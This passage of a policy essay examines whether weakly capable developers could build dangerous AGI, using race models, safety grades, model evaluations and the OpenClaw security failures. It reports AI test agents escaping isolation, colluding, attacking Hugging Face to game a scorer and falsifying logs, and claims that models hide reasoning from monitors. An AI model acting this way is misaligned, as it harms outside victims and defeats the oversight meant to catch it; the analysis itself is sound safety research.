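The risk falls as µ rises because skill matters more relative to cutting corners. A team can add at most 1 to its score by dropping every precaution. At µ = 1, that is always enough to catch a leader who takes full precautions. The skill gap between two teams is greater than 1 in a quarter of races at µ = 2, and in 81 percent at µ = 10. A trailing team then gains little by being reckless, so the leader can take more care.

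The race is more dangerous when teams know their own or each other's capabilities. A team that doesn't know it is weak has no reason to be desperate, and a leader that doesn't know a rival is close behind feels less pressure. Lower enmity also reduces the risk. For two teams with µ = 1, halving enmity to 0.5 lowers the risk to 0 when teams know no one's capabilities, to 0.56 when they know only their own, and to 0.42 when they know everyone's.

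Extra competitors usually increase the risk, but they reduce it when teams know only their own capabilities and µ is high. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and adding teams makes a weak winner less likely. At µ = 10 and an enmity of 1, the risk falls from 1.3 percent with two teams to 0.5 percent with five.

### The leader-only view as a premise

Armstrong and colleagues say in a footnote that only the winning team can cause a disaster, because any team that gets a disastrous AI first has by definition won. The race in their model ends there, so nobody builds a second, worse AI a few months later.

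The most capable team also wins in all three equilibria, so it causes any disaster that occurs in them. When the teams know nothing, they choose equal safety, and the most capable one finishes first. When they know more, the most capable team gives up just enough safety to stay in front. In the example above, the weak team won with a safety of 0.2 only because its rival had misjudged the race.

Citing this model as evidence that only the leading labs are dangerous would therefore be circular. But someone who accepts that view can still worry about followers. In the model, when capabilities are public, the second team determines how much care the leader takes, even though it never builds an AI. The third and fourth teams matter only in that having more teams in the race makes the leader likely to have a closer rival.

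### Luck, and losers who do harm

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, relaxed two of these assumptions. They studied two countries competing to build a powerful military technology, and added luck, so that the country with the higher score doesn't always win. If its lead in score is d, its chance of winning is

1 ÷ (1 + exp(−m × d)),

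where exp is the exponential function and m is decisiveness, which measures how surely a small lead wins the race. At m = 0 the race is a coin toss. With a lead of 0.2, a country has a 55 percent chance of winning at m = 1 and an 88 percent chance at m = 10.

Luck can make a race less safe by giving the weaker country a better chance of finishing first, since weaker countries tend to take less care. But it also reduces what either country gains by cutting corners, so both become more careful. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that this second effect is usually larger, so races are usually more dangerous when luck matters less. They expect luck to matter a lot early on, when nobody knows what will work, and little near the end.

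Luck also affects whether it is safer for countries to know each other's capabilities. In one set of simulations, with µ = 1.44 and enmity of 0.9, making capabilities public was safer than keeping them private when m was below about 6, and more dangerous when m was higher. When capabilities are public, some laggards learn that they are too far behind to bother racing, but others learn that they are close enough to win by taking a risk.

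The American missile program of the 1950s shows what can happen when competitors don't know each other's capabilities. In 1957 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that factories were turning out missiles like sausages. The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, so the United States rushed to build its own missiles, like a laggard desperate to catch up. By 1961 it had learned that it was actually ahead, with 40 intercontinental missiles to the Soviet Union's four.

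Emery-Xu and colleagues then let the loser contribute to the danger as well, for instance by running risky tests before the race ends. They defined overall safety as a weighted average,

overall safety = γ × winner's safety + (1 − γ) × loser's safety,

where γ is between 0.5 and 1. In the original model γ is 1, and the loser doesn't matter. Suppose that the winner chooses a safety of 0.9 and the loser 0.3. With all the weight on the winner, overall safety is 0.9. With equal weights it is 0.6, so the chance of a disaster rises from 10 to 40 percent.

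In the model, unlike in that illustration, both countries also change their choices in response to the new rule. Risk still rises as the loser's share grows, for two reasons. The loser is usually the less capable country, which has cut more corners in the hope of winning. Each country's caution also now affects only part of the danger, so each has less reason to be cautious and relies more on the other's caution. When neither country knows its own or the other's capability and enmity is 1, the safety they choose is proportional to γ unless it has reached its maximum, so moving from γ = 1 to equal weights halves it.

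In a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, Emery-Xu and colleagues concluded that if losers can cause a disaster, policymakers should shift their focus from less capable actors to more capable ones, even though the danger from losers seems to support paying more attention to weak competitors. A less capable actor then has more reason to be careful, because its precautions matter even if it loses, while a more capable one has more reason to take fewer precautions. They suggested giving the more capable actor incentives to be careful, for example by sharing safety knowledge with it.

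The advice usefully challenges the assumption that the weakest competitor is always the one to worry about, but it depends heavily on averaging the two levels of safety. An average suits a situation in which two countries contribute to a single shared risk. If each developer runs its own AI, and either AI could cause a catastrophe by itself, the world is safe only if both AIs are safe. If the two risks are independent, safety levels of 0.9 and 0.3 then give an overall safety of 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27, far below the average of 0.6.

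The best place to improve safety also changes. With equal weights, adding 0.1 to either developer's safety adds 0.05 to the total. With two separate AIs, raising the careful developer's safety from 0.9 to 1 increases overall safety only from 0.27 to 0.30, while raising the careless developer's from 0.3 to 0.4 increases it to 0.36. This again ignores how each developer would respond. Still, if a follower can cause a global disaster alone, the case for concentrating on the leader is much weaker than it appears in the model.

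### When does a laggard gamble?

*Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, models when competing states use a new technology before learning how to minimize its dangers. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the lagging state isn't very capable, that state doesn't use the risky technology unless it catches up. If the rivals are very hostile and the laggard is fairly close to the leader, it cuts corners to gamble for an advantage. In that case, catching up lowers the shared risk because the laggard no longer needs to gamble.

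A rough calculation with the payoffs used by Armstrong and colleagues shows why both hostility and ability matter. Suppose that if the laggard waits, its rival will succeed safely, which is worth 1 − e to the laggard. If it gambles, it wins with probability q and causes a disaster with probability d, and otherwise the rival succeeds as before. Gambling is then the better choice if

q × e > d × (1 − e).

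The laggard gambles when q × enmity is greater than d × (1 − enmity). With q = 0.2 and d = 0.1, it waits at an enmity of 0.3, because 0.06 is less than 0.07, but gambles at an enmity of 0.6, because 0.12 is more than 0.04. If it is so far behind that q is only 0.02, it waits even at an enmity of 0.6, because 0.012 is less than 0.04.

This supports the leader-only view that hopeless projects matter little, and it gives more reason to worry about the developers just behind the leaders. But it assumes that the laggard knows how dangerous its technology is. If the laggard that waited at an enmity of 0.3 wrongly puts the risk of disaster at 0.02 instead of 0.1, it compares 0.06 with 0.014 and goes ahead. A developer that doesn't understand what it has built is especially likely to make this mistake, even if it is neither hostile nor desperate.

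People do seem to take more risks when they are behind. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that participants in a simulated race were more likely to choose the unsafe option when they were lagging. They also responded to what their opponent had done in the previous round. This is useful evidence about how people behave in a race, but companies may behave differently because they have boards, customers and regulators.

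*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that can either race towards superintelligence or pause. It assumes that racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe, based on expert surveys. If both states consider losing control bad enough, both pause. In the "Subversion" case, only the leader pauses, because it fears a catastrophe and is likely to win anyway. The laggard keeps racing because it sees a small chance to overtake and considers the harm from a catastrophe low enough to accept.

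*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies and finds a similar pattern, but with much less alarming results. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and the risk of disaster depends on how far the more capable company has gone beyond what that research can make safe. In one equilibrium, the follower always races, while the leader advances to a chosen distance beyond the safe level and then pauses until safety research or the follower catches up.

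This model assumes the leader-only view, that only the more capable company affects the risk, so the follower's racing does no direct harm. Suppose safety research can handle a capability of 10, the leader has reached 12, and the follower has reached 11. The follower can then advance to 12 without increasing the risk.

The result also depends on both companies benefiting equally from safety research. If the follower couldn't apply most of that research and could safely handle a capability of only 8, its system at 11 would be further above its safe level than the leader's system at 12. The follower would then already be the greater risk, so a pause by the leader would remove less of the danger than the model implies.

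### More competitors of equal skill

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, assumed that a catastrophe at any leading lab would ruin all of them. Each lab chooses how much of its computing power to spend on making AI more capable. Going faster improves its odds of winning a commercial prize, but it bears only part of the extra risk it creates. Gan's calculations cover the period between AI that can automate machine learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field:

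| Number of labs | Share of compute spent on capability | Length of period | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| 3 | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| 4 or 5 | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

The risk rises here as labs are added because each lab has more rivals to take the prize from and bears a smaller share of the risk it creates, so it goes faster. The rise doesn't come simply from having more labs that might have an accident, because Gan divided the danger among them so that the total stayed the same at any given speed. When Gan instead gave each lab a fixed amount of danger, the total risk still rose with each lab added, from one to five.

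*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion from a different assumption, that an industry has a fixed pool of resources. In the model, splitting the pool among more companies shifts resources from safety towards speed, and makes AGI more likely to end in disaster if someone builds it.

Neither result is very informative about weak developers. In Gan's model, every lab has the same technology and its own full supply of computing power, so the fourth competitor is as strong as the other three. The 75 percent figure for three labs is also an input to the calculation. Gan took it from a scenario by the AI Futures Project and describes it as the upper end of a range that starts at 25 percent.

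Gan's work suggests that fast followers who copy the leaders might, surprisingly, weaken the leaders' incentive to race. In the model, if every lab published its findings immediately, none could get ahead by hurrying, so all would slow to the pace they would have chosen together. Real copying takes time, so a head start still helps, but a shorter one helps less. With Gan's figures, a one-year lead multiplies a lab's odds of beating a rival by about 2.5, while a four-month lead multiplies them by only about 1.35. However, Gan leaves out what happens when published findings reach foreign competitors.

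### Racing because a rival might be worse

A leader may also hurry because it thinks its competitors are dangerous. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, analyzed the final decision to deploy an AGI. Let V be the value of a safe AGI, π the probability that it is safe, D the cost of a disaster and I the cost of deployment. If the winner takes everything, the payoffs are

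leader: πV − (1 − π)D − I

follower: −(1 − π)D.

The follower suffers the same disaster as the leader, so the term containing D appears in both lines and cancels when a developer compares them. So leading is better than following whenever V is greater than I ÷ π, no matter how bad the disaster would be.

Suppose that deployment costs 10, a disaster costs 100 and the AGI has an 80 percent chance of being safe. A developer would rather lead than follow if V is above 10 ÷ 0.8 = 12.5. But it expects to be better off than if nobody deployed only if V is above (10 + 0.2 × 100) ÷ 0.8 = 37.5. Tan calls the range between these two values the "suicide region" because competitors deploy there even though they expect to lose by it. If a disaster cost 1,000, the lower limit would stay at 12.5 and the upper limit would rise to 262.5.

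Distrust makes this worse, because a developer that thinks its own AGI is safer than its rival's has an extra reason to go first. Tan calls this the "saviour premium." It equals D multiplied by the difference between the two probabilities of safety. In the example, suppose the developer still rates its own AGI as 80 percent likely to be safe but its rival's as only 75 percent. It would then deploy for any prize worth more than (10 − 100 × 0.05) ÷ 0.8 = 6.25. If it rated its rival's at 70 percent, this threshold would fall to zero, and it would deploy for any prize, however small.

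A leading lab may therefore speed up because it believes that a weakly competent developer could also create dangerous AGI. It may do so even if the belief is false, and two labs can each believe that the other is the reckless one.

Tan concludes that a worse potential disaster doesn't deter anyone, but Roussel et al. and Fudenberg and Koh found that competitors may hold back when the danger is great enough. They disagree mainly because they make different assumptions about what happens if one developer waits. Tan assumes that the race is already under way and the rival will deploy anyway, so waiting doesn't reduce the danger. In the other two models, waiting can reduce it because the rival may wait too.

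Tan's assumption is reasonable for two developers who are both about to finish, but much less convincing when the rival is a follower who needs another six months. The leader could then spend some of that time on safety and still deploy first, so believing that followers are careless gives it no good reason to deploy today.

### One bad judgment among many

A dangerous project can go ahead even if every developer means well. Suppose that several people can each take an action that would affect everyone, and that any of them who judges it beneficial will act. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, showed that the action will then happen too often, because a harmful action goes ahead if even one person misjudges it. They call this the unilateralist's curse.

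For example, many people could have introduced wild rabbits to Australia in the first half of the nineteenth century. In 1859 a wealthy landowner named Thomas Austin imported a dozen or two for hunting, reportedly saying that a few rabbits could do little harm. Their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

If each of n developers has a probability p of wrongly going ahead, and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one does so is

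1 − (1 − p)^n.

One of Bergal's readers used the same arithmetic. Five developers with a 5 percent chance each have a combined chance of 23 percent, while fifty developers with a 1 percent chance each have a combined chance of 39 percent. Many developers who are each less likely to cause harm can therefore be a greater danger than a few who are more likely to. If both groups existed, the combined chance would be 53 percent.

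The formula supports worrying about weak developers less than it seems to, because p has to include the chance that a developer can build the dangerous system at all. If a weak developer has a 2 percent chance of being able to build it and a 50 percent chance of going ahead if it can, its p is 1 percent. A developer that can't build it has a p of zero, and adding thousands more like it changes nothing. The curse therefore matters only once many developers can do the same dangerous thing.

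Independence means that one developer making the mistake doesn't change the probability that another will. This is rarely true of AI developers. They read the same papers, hire from the same companies and often build on the same open-weight models, so if one overlooks a flaw, the others may well overlook it too. The chance that at least one of the fifty developers makes the mistake would be 1 percent if they all erred together or not at all, and 50 percent if no two ever erred together. The 39 percent figure assumes independence, which lies between these extremes.

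Shared errors make it less likely that any developer goes wrong than independent errors would, but if one does, many others probably will too. Fifty copies of a mistake in different countries may be impossible to contain, even if a single one could be contained.

Developers can also allow for the unilateralist's curse. Someone unusually optimistic about an action can treat the fact that nobody else has taken it as evidence that it is a bad idea. Bostrom and colleagues calculated how cautious people should be in a simple case where actions are worth zero on average, and both their true values and people's errors have a standard deviation of 1. If two people are able to act, each should do so only if they estimate the value at more than 0.54. With four people, the threshold rises to 1. The developers could also vote, or leave the decision to an existing institution.

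*Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* makes the related point that the curse affects only agents who act on their own first impression without allowing for what others think. That describes a careless developer rather well, and a developer with poor judgment may be just as poor at judging how far to trust itself.

Bostrom and colleagues also considered the objection that people who defied general opinion have often done a lot of good. Daniel Ellsberg, for instance, leaked secret documents about the Vietnam War when most people with access to them presumably thought leaking them was wrong. Bostrom and colleagues replied that successes may be more memorable than failures. The objection is weaker for AGI if a single failure could be irreversible, because later successes couldn't make up for it.

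### What no race model can show

Each model starts from an assumption about who can cause a disaster, and that assumption largely determines how much weak competitors matter. Whether a weak competitor could cause a disaster in reality depends on facts about AI that the models leave out.

Safety in these models also depends mainly on a developer's willingness to pursue it. In *Racing to the Precipice*, any team, even one with no capability, can choose complete safety if it accepts a lower score. People who think a weakly competent developer could create dangerous AGI dispute this. To represent their view, a model would have to make the maximum safety a developer can reach depend on its skill. A weak team might then remain dangerous even with no rivals and no reason to hurry.

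Nobody has measured enmity, decisiveness or µ for the actual race to build AGI, and modest changes in them can reverse a model's result. Doubling µ from 1 to 2, for example, removed all the risk for two teams that knew nothing, and no evidence shows which value is closer to the truth. Emery-Xu and colleagues warn against relying too much on any one model, including theirs.

Most of the models also fix the number of competitors in advance, so they can't show how many weak developers would join or leave a race. Several predict that developers who fall behind will take less care, but real developers differ in more than their position in the race. A company may be cautious because of its founders' beliefs, its country's laws or its customers' demands, and a leader may be reckless for reasons unrelated to its rivals. Researchers therefore have to look at what developers do to learn which ones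 are careful.

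## Are the most capable developers also the most careful?

People who think even a weakly competent developer could create dangerous AGI usually assume that many AI projects proceed with little rigour, and that these are mostly the weaker ones. Decent evidence supports the first assumption, but the second is harder to check because outsiders mainly see what developers choose to publish.

### Counting AGI projects

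The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank that studies threats to civilization, has twice tried to list the world's AGI projects. *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Baum, 2017) found 45, and *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum, 2020) found 72 across 37 countries. Both surveys relied on public information, so they could easily have missed unpublicized projects, and Baum called 45 a lower bound. The increase may be due as much to better searching as to new projects.

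Most of the projects in both surveys showed no active work on safety. This only weakly supports the first assumption, because published statements are a poor guide to what projects do. Baum noticed, for example, that most corporate projects did not mention profit as a goal, though many presumably sought it. A project might likewise do safety work it doesn't mention, or exaggerate the little it does. Some of these projects were also too small to endanger anyone, even if they ignored safety.

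The surveys are out of date because a few companies that train very large models now do most of the important work. Far more people build software on top of those models. Researchers have studied the companies closely but know much less about everyone else.

### Grading the companies

The most systematic comparison is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks, collected public documents on nine companies and sent each a survey. Seven outside experts then graded the companies on 37 indicators in six areas. One of the seven was Robert Trager, who co-wrote two of the race models discussed above. The July 2026 edition gave these grades, with the overall score on the American scale, where 4.0 is an A:

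| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | C | C | D |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | D- | C- | F |
| Zhipu AI | D- (0.88) | F | C- | D- | F |
| Alibaba | D- (0.87) | F | C- | D- | F |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D- | F | D | F |
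| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | D- | F | F |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | F | F |

The companies with the best models got the best grades by a large margin, and the gap seems to be growing. Cumming (2025) wrote in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, which announced the previous edition, that the top performers were pulling away. Since then, Zhipu AI, xAI and DeepSeek have all dropped at least part of a grade. OpenAI also slipped, from C+ to C, and only Meta improved.

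xAI doesn't fit the pattern. It had the computing power for one of the largest training runs on record, yet it finished below two Chinese companies with far less. Nor do the Chinese companies do badly at everything. On current harms, Zhipu AI and Alibaba came just behind Google DeepMind and well ahead of Meta.

The grades don't certify how safely any model performs in use, according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026), because they mix technical testing with governance and openness. Ten of the 37 indicators concern information sharing alone. A company that does good work in private will score badly, while one with a large policy staff can raise its score by writing things down. The institute wants the Index to put pressure on companies' reputations, which gives them a reason to raise their scores this way. The Index also leaves out small developers and Moonshot,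 whose Kimi models have since become the strongest open-weight ones.

A narrower comparison ranked the companies differently. After several AI systems escaped from their test environments in the summer of 2026, Guidelight AI Standards graded five labs on their published plans for containing such an escape. According to ZURB, OpenAI came first with three points out of five, mostly because it had paused work and described the steps it took. Anthropic, first in the Index, was among the lowest, along with Meta, which showed no evidence of a plan. A lawyer offered one innocent explanation for publishing less detail, which is that a company that breaks a very specific public promise may face a claim for deceptive marketing.

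Even the leading developers have left gaps in their testing. The Future of Life Institute (2025) reported that Anthropic tested whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 could help inexperienced people with the basic steps of making a biological weapon, but ran no tests for chemical weapons.

### Testing the followers' models

Independent tests avoid some of these problems because they measure a model's behavior instead of its developer's paperwork. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) examined both the abilities and the safeguards of Zhipu AI's model. GLM-5.2 refused most requests for help with plainly malicious hacking, even when CAISI used a publicly known trick for getting around refusals. But when CAISI gave it ten tasks that involved building working attacks, without saying that the purpose was criminal, it never refused. It also answered sensitive questions about biology much more often than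 American models did.

GLM-5.2 did rather well on another test, in which CAISI hid instructions in emails, calendar entries and documents to see whether the model would abandon its user's task and carry out an attacker's. None of the publicly available attacks worked. Attacks that CAISI developed for each model were more successful. GLM-5.2 resisted more of these than other open-weight models did, but fewer than American closed models did.

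The nonprofit SaferAI judged GLM-5.2 more harshly. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's offensive hacking tasks or its biology tasks with possible military uses. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking test. The two sets of results are compatible if GLM-5.2 mainly recognizes harmful requests when the user states a bad intention. That would be a weak safeguard, since a criminal can leave the intention out.

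Zhipu AI published no safety framework for GLM-5.2, and CAISI found that the company had reported no results from its own tests of the model's safeguards, hacking ability or resistance to hijacking. This is perhaps the clearest sign that developers differ in how careful they are. A company may have good reasons to release a model that answers more questions, but without test results, outsiders can't tell whether it considered the risk.

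These comparisons are still somewhat unfair to open-weight developers. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers, without whatever protections Zhipu AI adds to its online service, but tested the American models with their companies' filters on. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) describes a safety index that uses the same approach to imitate a determined attacker. This is the right way to measure how much a model could help a criminal, but a poorer way to measure how hard the developer tried, because even a careful developer would lose those protections by publishing its weights. Still, the developer chooses to publish them, knowing that the protections will be lost.

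Closed models also differ a great deal among themselves. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* records how often attempts to trick a model into helping with chemical weapons succeed. The rate is 1.4 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. An attacker can keep trying, and if the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one works passes one half after 50 attempts on the OpenAI model and 12 on Google's. Whitehead (2026), in *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, reports that open-weight models did worst on the tracker. In a contest that Gray Swan ran in November 2026, the easiest of 24 models to break came from Nvidia, a company with plenty of money and engineers.

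### OpenClaw

A developer can release something risky without training a model. OpenClaw is free software that turns a language model, often one from a leading company, into an assistant that runs programs and handles accounts for its user. Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, started it as a personal project in late 2025, and it became hugely popular in early 2026.

Adversa AI's *OpenClaw security 101* (2026) says that over 100,000 developers trusted OpenClaw with passwords and access keys within weeks of its launch. The software kept them in plain text, where ordinary password-stealing programs could find them. According to ClawDocs' *Known Vulnerabilities*, OpenClaw with its original settings also accepted connections from anywhere on the internet, not only from the user's own computer. The number of installations that strangers could reach rose from about 1,000 to over 21,000 in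 less than a week.

Another flaw let an attacker take over an installation if its user clicked a malicious link. Tenable lists two more flaws that let outsiders run commands. Users could also install add-ons from a public marketplace, where anyone with a week-old account on the code-sharing site GitHub could offer one. In February 2026, the company Koi Security examined all 2,857 add-ons and found that 341, or 12 percent, were malicious. CoClaw's *The OpenClaw Security Nightmare* attributes 335 of those to a single coordinated campaign.

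The project fixed the one-click flaw in January, made the default settings safer and arranged for a scanning service to check new add-ons. But the marketplace was growing quickly. According to longform.social, audits were still finding that about one in twelve add-ons was malicious by the time the marketplace had passed 13,700. The same account reports 135,000 exposed installations in February and 63,070 in late March, though the two counts may have used different methods.

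Users are partly to blame. CertiK's *OpenClaw Security Report* describes bad configuration as at least as dangerous as faults in the code, because many people had turned off safeguards or given the software far more access than it needed. CertiK, Tenable and Adversa AI all sell security services, so they have an interest in making the problem sound serious, but the basic facts are not in much doubt.

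OpenClaw is good evidence that a tiny project can reach a great many people before anyone has checked whether it is safe. It is less useful as an example of an incompetent developer, because OpenAI thought well enough of Steinberger to hire him in February 2026, and much professional software has shipped with similar mistakes. The harm was also familiar, mostly theft and hijacked computers. OpenClaw used other companies' models, and the worst such software could do depends largely on those models.

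### The Hugging Face incident

The most serious known failure of control happened at a leading lab. In July 2026, OpenAI was using a set of tests called ExploitGym to measure how well several of its models could break into software. It launched tens of thousands of agents, copies of a model that work through a task by themselves. The agents were supposed to be cut off from the internet and from one another. Within days, hundreds of them were attacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers.

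METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had discovered a way to communicate and had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them later joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many of the agents that started looking for ways to cheat had tasks that could not be completed using the weakness they were supposed to exploit. They wanted to fool the automated scorer, and METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. Some also looked for ways to falsify the records of their own actions, and METR found small falsifications in about 7 percent of the records it checked.

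Agents joined the attack even though they recognized that it was outside their assigned tasks. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes one that hesitated to run unauthorized code on Hugging Face's systems, then went ahead after another agent posted "GO". Others called the activity unethical and left. The attack was also unnecessary for most of the agents, because they already had answers that the scorer would have accepted. They wrongly believed it would check how they got them.

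METR's account has limits. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had to rely on AI tools, which they said were often unreliable, to read most of the material. OpenAI could remove confidential details, though METR said that OpenAI had removed nothing else important to the conclusions except where noted in the report. The investigation did not cover the later break-in, in which agents got into OpenAI's own research systems and, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), read 956 stored secrets.

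OpenAI had several chances to stop this. In late May, a team there saw an agent using a message board and other agents reaching the internet. On June 27, a security tool raised an alert, and the staff on duty decided the evaluation could continue. In early July, the agents' activity caused an outage. OpenAI rebuilt the affected system and resumed testing without understanding what the agents had been doing.

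OpenAI had also already built much of what it needed, including monitors that read a model's written reasoning and flag dangerous plans. It used these monitors on much of its other work, but not on these tests. By its own estimate, its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. OpenAI had also run the tests without the instructions and controls in its public version of ChatGPT, which it later found could make a model over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during the same tests.

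OpenAI, which is as skilled as any company in the world, was careless here, even though the Safety Index had ranked it first for risk assessment that same month, partly for the breadth of its evaluations. But the incident also required skill, because a much weaker developer's agents would probably have got stuck on the impossible tasks and achieved nothing, even with the same monitors off.

OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". It paused part of the training of its newest models, for two weeks according to Fortune (2026), and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. It now requires monitoring whenever it trains or tests a model that has access to tools and is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved. Staff who receive a severe alert should pause the work unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI is also training its models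 to stop or ask for help when a task is broken, which may have reduced cheating. On Gray Swan's test of how often agents cheat at ordinary tasks, GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs, compared with 8.0 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen.

The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reports that in July OpenAI had dissolved the team responsible for its framework for dealing with dangerous capabilities. OpenAI described this as streamlining.

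Anthropic also said that three Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real organizations during badly configured tests. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that the UK's AISI recorded 19 unsanctioned actions during its own hacking tests, including attempts to create fake identities online and to slip malicious code into an open-source project. Two involved GPT-5.6 Sol, and most of the rest came from Mythos 5, a model made by Anthropic, which had just received the highest grade in the Index.

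### Doubts inside the leading labs

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports that many employees no longer believe their companies can safely release their strongest models. The report draws on what more than two dozen people familiar with debates at the two companies told Axios in November 2026. In internal tests, those models had been hard, and perhaps impossible, to contain or control. Some insiders thought researchers could fix this, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Several employees said executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were.

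OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that its responsibility begins in training. It said it might slow down or hold back even if that had drawbacks, and that it had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to improve security.

Anonymous sources can be unrepresentative, and "many employees" could mean almost any share of two large workforces. But people have said similar things under their own names. In September, Anthropic's head of alignment wrote that development was quickly becoming too fast "for us to keep safe." That month the researcher Marks left Anthropic and told Fortune (2026) that the most senior employees were the most worried. Marks said companies carry on because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors, the motive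 called the saviour premium in Tan's model.

As a remedy, OpenAI now relies heavily on monitors that read its models' reasoning. But Mills' sources said that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a false version to satisfy the people watching. If so, a lab could take every precaution it knows and still miss a dangerous plan. The Index's reviewers had made a related complaint, that "detection is not prevention."

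### How care relates to skill

One reading of this evidence is that more capable developers are more careful. The Index and the tests of GLM-5.2 support this reading. It is also plausible because leading labs can afford large safety teams, they have business customers who ask questions, and governments watch them. Some of their researchers also joined because they were worried about AI. But the correlation is far from perfect, as xAI shows, and it partly reflects which developers write the most about safety.

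Another reading is that care depends on management, competition and habit, and has little to do with skill. OpenAI's unused monitors fit this reading well, as does the Index's finding that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause in dangerous circumstances. But if these factors explained everything, the grades should be more scattered than they are.

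The evidence best fits the view that leading labs take more care than followers but need to take even more than they do, because their systems can do more damage. As an invented example, suppose a leading lab's agents attempt 1,000 dangerous actions a month and the lab stops 99 percent of them, while a follower's less capable agents attempt 20 and the follower stops 75 percent. The leading lab is far more careful, but it lets through ten dangerous actions a month and the follower lets through five. A company could therefore deserve the best safety grade in the industry and still be the most dangerous company in it.

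Large labs are also watched more closely than small developers, which skews any comparison between them. The public knows about the Hugging Face incident because the victim noticed the intrusion, OpenAI traced it to its own agents and METR spent days inside the company. A small developer might have neither useful records nor anyone to read them, and its victims might never learn whose software had attacked them. The lack of similar stories about weak developers is therefore poor evidence that they are safe. Scrutiny also reveals the large labs' precautions as well as their failures, which helps their safety grades because those grades depend on visible precautions.

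The followers' lack of care will matter more as their models improve. They have been four to seven months behind in hacking, so by early 2027 they could match the publicly released model involved in the Hugging Face attack. They could match the unreleased model that led the attack somewhat later. OpenAI's agents got out because OpenAI had not switched on monitors it already had. Some followers may not have built any monitors, and once a developer publishes a model's weights, other people can run it without monitoring.

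## Whom should rules and agreements reach?

Rules have to apply while someone is still building a model or deciding whether to publish its weights, so governments must choose in advance which developers to watch.

The leader-only view makes it fairly easy to decide whom to regulate. If only the most capable companies can create dangerous AGI, a government can license those few companies, put auditors in their offices or have them sign an agreement, and leave everybody else alone. These companies are easy to find and can afford to comply.

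If a weakly competent developer could create dangerous AGI, rules would also have to cover small projects and whatever their developers rely on, including chips, open weights and published research. Most of those projects will never endanger anyone. Governments would have to inspect privately owned computers and restrict what scientists may publish, and many people who think AGI is dangerous would still say those measures go too far.

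### Laws aimed at the largest developers

Lawmakers have mostly targeted the developers that train the largest models. Three American states have passed laws for these "frontier" developers, and the European Union's AI Act sets special duties for the largest general-purpose models. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) and the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) summarize the state laws.

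| Law | Whom it covers | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | Developers that train a model with more than 10^26 FLOP, with the heaviest duties for those earning over $500 million a year | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Large frontier developers earning over $500 million a year | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours |
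| Illinois, SB 315 (from January 2027) | Large frontier developers | Similar duties, plus an independent audit every year from 2028 |
| EU AI Act (these duties since August 2025) | Providers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, whatever they earn | Test models, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents, secure the model |

The state laws mainly require developers to disclose what they do. A company can satisfy much of SB 53 by publishing a mediocre safety plan and following it. The audits in Illinois should be more demanding because someone outside the company will check.

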